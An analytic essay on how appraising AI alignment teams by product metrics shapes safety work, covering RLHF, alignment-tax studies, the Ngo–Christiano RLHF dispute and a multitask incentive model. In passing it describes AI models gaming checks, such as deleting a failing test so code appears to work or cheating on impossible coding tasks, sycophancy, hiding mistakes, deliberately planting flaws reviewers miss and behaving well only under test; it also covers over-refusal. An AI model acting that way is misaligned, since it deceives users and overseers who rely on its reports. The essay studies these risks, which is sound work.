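# What happens to safety research when alignment teams are judged by product quality

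## What it means to judge an alignment team by product quality

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ alignment teams, whose researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Some companies place these researchers inside the groups that build their models and judge their work partly by how much it improves the product. Product quality here means whatever a company measures about a released model, such as which answers users prefer, how many customers stay, how often the model completes a task, how many people complain, and how much revenue comes in.

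A researcher with three months and a fixed computing budget might have to choose between two projects. The first would reduce complaints that the company's chatbot agrees with users who are plainly wrong. The second would study how supervisors could tell whether a future model had deliberately left flaws in software too intricate for them to check. If the first project works, the company will be able to measure the improvement by the end of the quarter. The second may not improve any of the company's metrics for years, and if the feared failure never happens, nobody will know whether the work prevented it or was unnecessary. A researcher whose promotion depends on product quality has an obvious reason to choose the first project, but the question is how often that reason decides the choice.

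Companies make the same choice on a larger scale. *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. The report covered research in general, so it is evidence of a pull towards the product but only weak evidence of how safety work fared.

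### Alignment and capability

Capability is how well a model performs tasks, whatever its aims. An assistant that writes excellent code but quietly deletes a failing test so that the code appears to work is capable and poorly aligned. The post *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, written mainly for people who work on capabilities, defines alignment work more loosely, as ensuring that systems are safe, reliable and in line with human values. That definition covers a lot of ordinary engineering, so the number of people a company says are working on alignment may include many ordinary engineers.

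Product alignment means that current models behave well in ordinary use, which customers can notice and pay for. The complaints project is an example. Long-horizon safety research, such as the supervision project, deals with failures of future or more capable systems and has little effect on today's product.

The border between product work and long-horizon alignment work is blurry. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists scalable oversight, the supervision of models that outperform humans, among the topics where alignment and capability advance together. That is plausible, since a technique that helps people grade very hard answers also gives a company better training data. So a company could fund some long-horizon work for commercial reasons. But customers do not complain about flaws they cannot find, so it has much less commercial reason to look for deliberate flaws that reviewers miss.

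The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse some harmless ones too, and extra testing can delay a launch. The tax is negative when alignment improves performance, and the essay *Alignment is capability* goes as far as equating the two. If the tax were negative everywhere, judging alignment researchers by product quality would have no downside, because the best-aligned model would also be the best product. Much of the disagreement is about whether this holds for failures that users cannot see.

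### How RLHF works

The usual example of a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. A company starts with a base model that has learned to continue text, and normally trains it on examples of good answers. It then applies RLHF in three steps.

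1. People compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The company collects many thousands of these choices.
2. Engineers train a reward model on the choices. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the standard version, the gap between two scores predicts the choice: the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 2 means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time.
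3. Engineers train the original model against the reward model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They then maximise the average of r minus β × drift, where drift measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and β sets how much that matters.

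In the last step, a reward model rates the answers instead of people, and its ratings are only an estimate of what people would choose. With enough training against that estimate, the language model starts to produce answers that score well without being good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The drift penalty slows this process but doesn't correct for people sometimes preferring the worse answer. Raters can't mark down flaws they don't notice, and even a perfect model of human preferences would reward flattery if people like flattery.

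OpenAI describes its own use of this kind of training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

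OpenAI also used the same clicks as one of the measures in its standard pre-launch trial with a small number of users. Because training and the trial both relied partly on the clicks, the trial was unlikely to expose whatever the clicks missed. If managers also appraise staff by the clicks, a third safeguard depends on the same measurement.

### Three jobs in one team

An alignment team may improve the model, find faults in it, and advise on or block its release. Teams often do more than one of these. Anthropic lists both "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight" as its alignment team's work, so the same team helps train the assistant Claude and tests whether Anthropic's models stay honest and harmless. The team's stated purpose includes the risks of future models as well as Claude's present behaviour.

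Product quality is a fairly good measure for improving a model. A researcher who makes the chatbot more accurate can show the result, and users will tell the company if a change that looked good in the laboratory is annoying in practice. The weakness, as with RLHF, is that the researcher learns to fix what users notice.

Product quality is a poor measure of work that finds faults. Reporting a fault doesn't by itself improve the model, and repairing it may delay the schedule by weeks. Under product metrics, the colleague who fixes the fault gets the credit, and the most credit goes to fixing faults that users had already noticed, which the company least needed a specialist to find. Careful and careless searches that find nothing also score the same.

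With release decisions, the figures capture only one of the two possible mistakes. If an adviser holds back a safe model, the company can estimate the lost sales. If she approves a dangerous one, the harm eventually becomes visible, but that may happen long after her appraisal, and until then the launch looks like a success. When she correctly holds back a dangerous model, the harm doesn't happen, so there is nothing to record.

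Someone who trains a model and then tests it is evaluating her own work, but she also knows better than an outsider where the model is likely to fail.

### Location, reward and authority

People arguing about safety teams often fail to distinguish where a team sits, what the company rewards it for, and whether it can stop a release. An embedded team is part of, and reports to, the organisation that builds or ships the product. An independent team is managed, funded and appraised from outside that organisation. Stop authority is a recognised power to block or delay a release.

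Suppose a team knows, a week before launch, that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. The outcomes below are invented, but none would be unusual.

| Where the team sits | What the company rewards | Stop authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Product quality | No | The team reports the fault. A product manager sets it against good user ratings and launches. |
| Embedded | Product quality | Yes | The team could hold the launch, but a delay would cut its own bonus. It settles for a promise to fix the next version. |
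| Embedded | Serious faults found before launch | Yes | The team spotted the fault months ago, working beside the people who train the model. It holds the launch until they repair it. |
| Independent | Serious faults found before launch | No | The team sends a blunt report to the chief executive, who reads it and launches. |
| Independent | The company's share price | Yes | Nobody in the product organisation can punish the team for a delay. The stock market can. |
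| Independent | Serious faults found before launch | Yes | The team holds the launch. It first received the model ten days ago and may have missed other faults. |

A team's place on the organisation chart therefore matters less than it seems to. Even an independent team can have strong incentives to approve a launch, and an embedded team with the power to refuse one can have good reasons never to do so.

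A test can also have the authority to stop a launch, and that authority may cover only some harms. According to OpenAI, at the time of the April 2025 update, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. It used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (inventing facts) more to track progress. OpenAI also had expert testers try each model by hand. They could raise concerns but not block a launch, and some reported that this model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user figures look good, but did not say who would decide.

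The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September 2026, separates some of the work that alignment teams combine. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The committee and the internal team are also supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

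Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. These arrangements concern where oversight sits, and none of the four layers Mascellino describes includes an explicit power to hold back a release or a rule on how a company should appraise its internal team.

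### Two expectations about embedding

Some expect embedding to make safety staff more effective. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that when OpenAI put its safety teams under a joint head of research and safety in 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions. A team that first sees a model at the final check can do little except approve or delay it.

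*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* adds reasons for researchers to stay close to current models. New designs can make old methods stop working. For example, a model that accepts much longer inputs gives attackers more room to hide instructions, and a new architecture may require different tools for studying a model's inner workings. Researchers who know the company's systems can also run experiments faster, and their results have a better chance of ending up in a leading model.

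Others expect embedding to narrow the research agenda (the questions a team chooses or gets funding to study) and weaken the team's power to object. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes critics' view that a safety team reporting inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, made a related complaint when he resigned in 2024, reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The agenda can narrow without a manager forbidding anything, because researchers notice which proposals get computing time and know who writes their appraisals.

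Both expectations could be right about the same team. It might win many small arguments about training data but lose the argument about the launch date. It might also make current models much better behaved while its long-term projects lapse one by one.

Some kinds of evidence would help show whether embedding safety staff in product teams gives them influence or narrows their work. A release that a company changed or delayed because embedded staff objected would support the case for influence. If long-horizon questions disappeared from a team's work after a move, while its headcount stayed level, that would support the case for narrowing. Resignations are harder to interpret, because people leave for many reasons and satisfied staff rarely publish letters. A bad outcome after a merger doesn't show that the merger caused it, because a company that had already lost interest in long-horizon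 safety might reorganise for that reason.

AI labs have only a few years of history, most of it behind closed doors. Drug makers, car makers and online platforms have dealt with the same conflict for longer and left more of a public record. Drug companies have quality units with the legal power to reject a batch, so they best show what the power to stop a product achieves when it doesn't depend on a manager's goodwill. Car makers employ safety engineers alongside the people who design and sell the cars, and accident investigations and recalls sometimes reveal, years later, who knew about a defect and what they did. Platforms have trust-and-safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content in companies that also measure how long users stay. They are probably the closest match to AI labs, because the harm can come from the same thing that users respond to. The drug comparison is the loosest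 in one respect, because a quality unit can test a batch against a written specification, and nobody has yet written one for an aligned model that a laboratory could test in the same way.

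## Training results behind the claim that alignment improves capability

The hope that alignment pays for itself rests on two premises. The first is that useful work requires understanding what people mean. For example, an assistant that deletes a failing test has done the job wrong, however well it writes code. The second is that alignment training teaches models to recognise such intentions and act on them. If both are true, a company that wants a useful model will fund alignment for profit. The essay *Alignment is capability* argues for the most extreme form of this view.

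For ordinary tasks, a model's usefulness clearly depends on understanding people. But a model could recognise people's intentions without serving them, as a con artist does with his victims. So the argument depends mostly on whether training makes models serve people's intentions, including when raters can't tell whether they do. Companies' behaviour offers some support. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all adopted RLHF, and a competitor with no interest in catastrophic risk would have had much the same reason to, because people prefer the resulting models.

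### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. They trained GPT-3 first on the examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts, and then with RLHF, using rankings for another 33,000. The resulting model was called InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At 175 billion parameters each, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples.

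Plain GPT-3, which lost that comparison, had been trained only to continue text. In one example chosen by Ouyang and colleagues, someone asks in French for a story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 replies with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT writes the story. GPT-3 could presumably have written one too with a better prompt, so the training seems to have made an existing ability much easier to use rather than adding a new one, a distinction that would hardly matter to a customer.

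InstructGPT also showed an alignment tax. It did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The reward favored these skills only when they improved answers to customers' prompts. About 57% of those prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. The model could therefore please customers more while its benchmark scores fell.

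The remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the quantity that RLHF maximises, which became:

average of (r − β × drift) + γ × average log-probability of GPT-3's original training text

The coefficient γ sets how much weight the pretraining text gets in training. Adding this pretraining term reduced the drops in performance on all the tests and raised InstructGPT's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, without greatly changing what raters preferred. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, worked less well because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

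The safety results were mixed. InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers to tasks where the prompt contained everything it needed, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request. When asked for toxic text, it produced far more than GPT-3 did, because it had learned to follow users' intentions, including bad ones. Contractors at first rated whether answers were potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text.

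Anthropic set out to train for harmlessness as well. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had already found that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. Anthropic then applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Some crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so that the model could learn to avoid such answers.

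Small models scored worse on standard tests after RLHF, a drop Bai and colleagues call a "severe" alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the tests included no solved examples, and about the same when they included a few. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was required, which solved examples would also have shown them. RLHF also improved the programming performance of models already specialised in code. Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capability with "an almost-categorical no".

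Their own data complicate that conclusion. A reward model trained mainly on the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, which means it systematically favoured the harmful one. A company that rewarded only helpfulness would have been training its model to give harmful answers whenever a user wanted something dangerous. Training on both kinds of choice solved much of the problem, and larger models handled the mixture better. But someone had to decide to collect the harmlessness data, and user satisfaction would have been a poor guide in those conversations because the users were trying to get harmful answers.

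Bai and colleagues also checked for the Goodhart effect by training two reward models on separate halves of the data, then using one to train the assistant and the other to score it. The two models' scores were fairly similar for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, as would be expected if the assistant had begun to exploit quirks in the model it was trained against.

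### Reasoning models and the safety tax

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects such models. They started with s1.1-32B, a version of the general model Qwen-32B-instruct that other researchers had trained further in reasoning. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions from one of two datasets. SafeChain gave long reasoning before each safe answer, while DirectRefusal gave a short stock thought and a flat refusal.

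| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid this loss, defines the safety tax as a negative value of Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. The tax here is 7.1 points for SafeChain and 30.9 for DirectRefusal, which left the model reasoning worse than it had before its reasoning training. That reasoning training had also made the model less safe, more than tripling its share of harmful answers, although it wasn't intended to affect safety.

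It is doubtful how far this result applies to commercial models. DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. Its stock thoughts may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of learning to refuse. The harm measure is also rather crude. One of the "harmful" questions is a request for the Spanish equivalent of the F-word. The original model answered correctly. The SafeChain version gave vulgar words but not the correct one, so its answer was no safer and slightly less useful.

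The size of the tax also varied with the model. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek-derived reasoning model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1 point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. The SafeChain paper had reported gains in reasoning on some tests, so even whether the training helps or hurts reasoning seems to depend on the details.

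Researchers have since found ways to shrink the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and taking safety examples from a reasoning model's own output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging models worked best in an early study of RLHF's side effects, though a slight loss remained. Even a slight loss could determine whether a company launches a model if a competitor's model is about equally capable.

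Reasoning and safety can also go together in finished models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The researchers credit the models' ability to reflect before answering. That may be right, but the developers also chose how much safety training to give each model, and a ranking of finished models can't show whether that training reduced their capability.

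### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

The best recent evidence for a negative tax comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's standard reinforcement learning with training on realistic conversations. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered twelve fields, from law to engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits under pressure and had its own grading criteria. The traits included truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility, which means staying open to human correction. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but received only OpenAI's standard training.

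The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations from outside the new training data. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. When the new conversations covered only health, the model still improved in unrelated areas. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the baseline.

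| Measure | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Refusals in everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Refusals in alignment tests | 13.2% | 23.9% |

The gains in science and software are larger than chance would easily explain, but the other two capability gains could be noise. The margins of error reflect variation between test answers, not between identical training runs, so a lucky run could account for part of the improvement. Refusals nearly doubled, and a product manager might notice that before anything else in the table. The extra refusals don't explain the better behaviour, because where neither model refused, the trait-trained one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

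Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control that matters more than their main result for a team judged by product quality. They trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. That model showed no significant improvement on any of the ten alignment and health evaluations they checked, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. So rewarding helpfulness did not make the model better behaved, even though rewarding good behaviour may have made it more capable. If this holds more widely, a company can't rely on training for usefulness to produce alignment and has to reward alignment separately, as Bai and colleagues did with harmlessness.

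In a shorter account of the experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues add that OpenAI already uses health data at several stages of training, to serve hundreds of millions of users, and that models trained on a lot of it do especially well on alignment tests. In this case, the same data seems to serve both commercial and alignment interests.

A model that detects when it is being tested might behave better only during tests. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use, which makes detection less likely. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, well below its average across all the evaluations.

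These studies also measure the tax from different starting points. Ouyang and colleagues compared their model with one that only continued text, and almost any training in following instructions would have looked good by that comparison. Huang and colleagues compared theirs with a finished reasoning model, which had more capability to lose. The OpenAI experiment comes closest to the choice a company faces, because it tests whether the same computing power would have been more useful elsewhere, but it leaves out the researchers' time. If the people who devised the fifteen traits could have improved the product more by doing other work, a firm that cares only about the product would still count the project as a loss.

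### From average usefulness to safe advanced systems

Suppose alignment research does make models more useful on average. Critics of the negative-tax argument point out that people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities:

- how much the average piece of alignment work takes away from, or adds to, the usefulness of AI
- how much harder a transformative AI system (one that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) is likely to be to build if it must also be safe
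- how much harder the easiest safe system of that kind is to build than the easiest dangerous one.

The experiments above concern how useful alignment techniques are on average. That average can be positive even if building a safe advanced system remains much harder than building an unsafe one. For example, a lab might have ten alignment techniques, nine of which improve its chatbot. The tenth halves the model's speed, but a much more capable successor would be dangerous without it. If the lab chooses techniques by product quality, it will adopt the first nine and truthfully report that alignment is good for business, but leave out the one it most needs.

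Something similar can happen within a single technique such as RLHF, which rewards helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. Companies adopt it because it is worth having overall, but users complain about the refusals. If a company told its raters to ignore harm, many customers might well prefer the result. RLHF as a whole can therefore have a negative alignment tax even when its harmlessness training has a positive one.

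Some alignment researchers go further and say that aligning products and aligning superintelligence are different problems. The second, which they regard as the original problem, is to build a system so that things would go well even if it became far more capable than people. Tests and customer complaints become unreliable when the system understands the test better than the testers do and has reasons to influence the result.

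They also worry about models building their successors. If each generation had an independent 2% chance of permanently losing some essential safety property, the probability of that property surviving 50 generations would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, but a risk that looks tolerable at each launch can become intolerable over a series of them.

Other researchers think this standard is too strict. Under it, a system isn't aligned if someone can use it to write attacks that remove other models' safeguards and then use those models for dangerous research. But people who build defences need to study such attacks, and a model cut off from the outside world may be unable to tell who is asking. Protection could also come from outside the model. If governments watched for dangerous AI projects, as they do for nuclear weapons programmes, a model's own refusals would matter less.

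Optimists and pessimists also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Optimists ask for evidence that present methods will fail on stronger models, since a model trained on written principles might pass them on to its successors more firmly each time. Pessimists answer that a developer should show that the methods will work before relying on them. The OpenAI experiment somewhat supports the optimists' view. Good behaviour learned in health conversations carried over to coding, and the trait-trained model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts. But the experiment tested transfer between subjects at one level of capability, on tasks that graders could mark, so it doesn't show what happens when nobody can mark the answer.

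It is easier to test whether alignment improves faster than capability as models grow stronger. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait scores rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.5, so these traits have been improving under ordinary commercial development. Corrigibility and the ability of models to explain their own thinking were among the remaining weak spots. Both matter a great deal for supervising a powerful system, and customers plausibly reward them less than accuracy, though one set of scores can't establish that this is why they remain weak.

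### The dispute over RLHF

If alignment work makes models more useful, it may also lead to dangerous models sooner. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that roughly this happened, and that the distinction between alignment and capability research lost most of its meaning.

Ngo's history starts with scalable oversight. Researchers such as Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had proposed methods for it, and they saw RLHF as a first step. At OpenAI, RLHF led to InstructGPT. OpenAI researchers also built WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. As Ngo remembers it, the argument for calling this alignment work was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that a paper presented as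 an improvement in alignment. Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main model, and quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Ngo argues that these projects looked very much like what a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have chosen. He makes a similar complaint about Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who he thinks were inventing a capable assistant in order to have something to align. He also objects that "harmless" came to cover politically contested speech as well as danger. He still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important, but would give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry.

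Christiano defends his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would be hard to study the deeper problems without first building the simple solution and seeing where it failed. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same parts. He also thinks others would have built RLHF or something equally good without him. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

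Part of Christiano's defence of RLHF is that it mattered less to ChatGPT than people suppose. He thinks supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He adds that holding RLHF back would have hidden what models could do, so progress would have come later and more abruptly.

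Ngo replies that this last argument can excuse almost anything. If researchers speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time arguing that something else will slow progress later, eventually nothing will be left to slow it. He is also unpersuaded that somebody else would have built RLHF, because the people most likely to have built it were also alignment researchers making the same argument. *A note about differential technological development* disputes a related justification, that a piece of research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capability. Some alignment work has to be done in sequence, so if research brings advanced AI two years closer, extra staff can't make up for the lost time.

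In discussing ChatGPT, Ngo cites the finding that raters preferred the small InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times larger. The larger model was plain GPT-3, but Ngo takes it to be one with supervised training, which would make the finding powerful evidence against Christiano. InstructGPT had been through both supervised training and RLHF, so the comparison with GPT-3 can't show which of the two made raters prefer it. The confusion is understandable, because Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised model as the baseline for their other comparisons.

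One of those comparisons supports Ngo better. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time, and raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned what its own graders liked. RLHF does seem to have made the product noticeably better. It is much less certain that RLHF made the difference between a research curiosity and ChatGPT, because raters' choices between two answers are weak evidence of how the public would have received a free, easy-to-use chatbot that was somewhat worse.

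The two men are closer on what counts as alignment research. Christiano also rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and says that research in this area should address important failures, such as answers that human supervisors can't easily judge. Ngo complains that the companies took the first step but never properly took the next one. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. He doesn't say whether the ideas failed or the researchers moved to work that was easier to turn into a product.

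## What incentive theory predicts about safety work that is hard to measure

Economists have a standard model of jobs that employers can only partly measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced it with a dispute about schools. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, to make them work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both sides could be right, since a teacher can work harder and still give a worse education. One teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers to raise her own rating.

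Earlier models mostly treated a job as a single task, so better rewards produced more work. When a job has two tasks, rewards also affect how the employee divides her attention between them. An alignment researcher is in the teacher's position if her company can measure product alignment but not long-horizon research.

### A researcher with two tasks

Suppose a researcher puts effort e₁ into product alignment and e₂ into long-horizon research. The personal cost of this work, in tiredness and lost time, is:

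½(e₁² + e₂²) + g·e₁·e₂

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort on a task is harder for her than the one before. The number g describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and economists call the tasks substitutes. If g is negative, effort on one makes the other easier, and the tasks are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws a parallel with AI systems, where improving one quality of the output can affect another.

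The researcher cares about both kinds of work, and her own motivation is worth 1 to her per unit of either. The company pays a bonus of a per unit of e₁ and nothing for e₂. She adds effort to each task until the next unit costs her as much as it brings in:

e₁ + g·e₂ = 1 + a

e₂ + g·e₁ = 1

Solving the two equations gives her efforts.

| g | Bonus a | Product alignment, e₁ | Long-horizon research, e₂ |
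|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When g is 0.5, a bonus of 1 ends her long-horizon research, although she cares about it as much as before and nobody has told her to stop. Her total effort rises from 1.33 to 2, so her manager sees her working harder. When g is −0.5, the same bonus increases her long-horizon research by a third. Promotion or extra computing time would have the same effect as money if it depended on e₁.

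People therefore disagree about the effects of embedding partly because they disagree about the sign of g. Those who expect embedded researchers to do more of everything assume that the two kinds of work help each other, while those who expect the research agenda to narrow assume that they compete.

### What decides the sign of g

In a laboratory, shared tools and models lower g, because a researcher who already works on the current model can set up a long-horizon study of it faster than an outsider can. Scarce time and computing power raise g, because an hour or a chip used for one project isn't available for the other. The sign of g may well change over the year, since the tools might matter more in a quiet month and the shortage of hours and chips more in the weeks before a launch.

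Evidence that alignment improves capability doesn't show that g is negative, because g concerns the researcher's own costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that complementarity in those costs can change the best incentives a great deal, while complementarity in what the employer gains has no similar effect. A company may benefit from having both a pleasant chatbot and a reliable test for hidden flaws, but that doesn't make the test easier to develop for someone busy with the chatbot.

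The usefulness of long-horizon work does matter if it affects the figures that determine the bonus. Suppose each unit of e₂ adds k to the measured product score. The second condition becomes e₂ + g·e₁ = 1 + k·a, and a larger bonus increases long-horizon research whenever k is greater than g.

A product bonus would therefore affect some long-horizon projects much more than others. Scalable oversight may have a fairly high k because it also improves training data, while looking for deliberately hidden flaws probably has a k close to zero. A fault report that delays a launch has a negative k, so the bonus could discourage such reports even if g is also slightly negative.

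*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers avoid advancing general capabilities as a side effect. One of its examples is that improving an agent's model of the world can prevent unintended consequences but also makes the agent more capable. A researcher who followed this advice would tend to choose low-k projects, which a product bonus rewards least.

### Pay and job design

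Suppose an extra unit of product alignment is worth B₁ to the company and an extra unit of long-horizon research is worth B₂. If the researcher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus in this example is:

a = B₁ − g·B₂

With g at 0.5, the best bonus is zero if the company values long-horizon research twice as much as product alignment. With g at −0.5 and each task worth 1, the best bonus is 1.5. This is more than the product work is worth by itself, because the bonus also encourages long-horizon research. If the researcher dislikes risk and luck affects the measure, the best bonus is closer to zero.

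This advice assumes an employer who wants the unmeasured work. If a company puts no value on long-horizon research, its B₂ is zero, so it should pay the full bonus and will see no loss when the research stops. Better contracts help only when a company values the research but has made a mistake about incentives.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest case for fixed pay concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't easily measure his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and time spent on one leaves less for the other, the best contract pays nothing extra for speed. This is true even if the builder doesn't mind risk, as long as he is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they worry about the problem, so they probably meet that condition.

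An employer can also separate the jobs. When the model has two identical employees, the employer does best by giving one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with stronger incentives for the first. Regulators require drug companies to keep their quality staff separate for a related reason.

In the worked example, whether separating the tasks helps a laboratory depends on g and the size of the bonus. With g at 0.5, two researchers who each do both tasks put a combined 1.33 into long-horizon research with no bonus, 0.67 with a bonus of 0.5, and nothing with a bonus of 1. If one of them does only long-horizon research, she puts in 1 whatever her colleague earns, so separation produces more long-horizon research once the bonus exceeds 0.25. With g at −0.5 and no bonus, the two researchers would put in 4 if each did both tasks, so separating them would reduce long-horizon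 research by three-quarters.

Employers can also restrict competing activities, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect them to do so most where performance is hard to measure. Their example of a restricted activity was personal business during working hours. A laboratory might similarly forbid managers to borrow researchers from long-term projects for a product launch.

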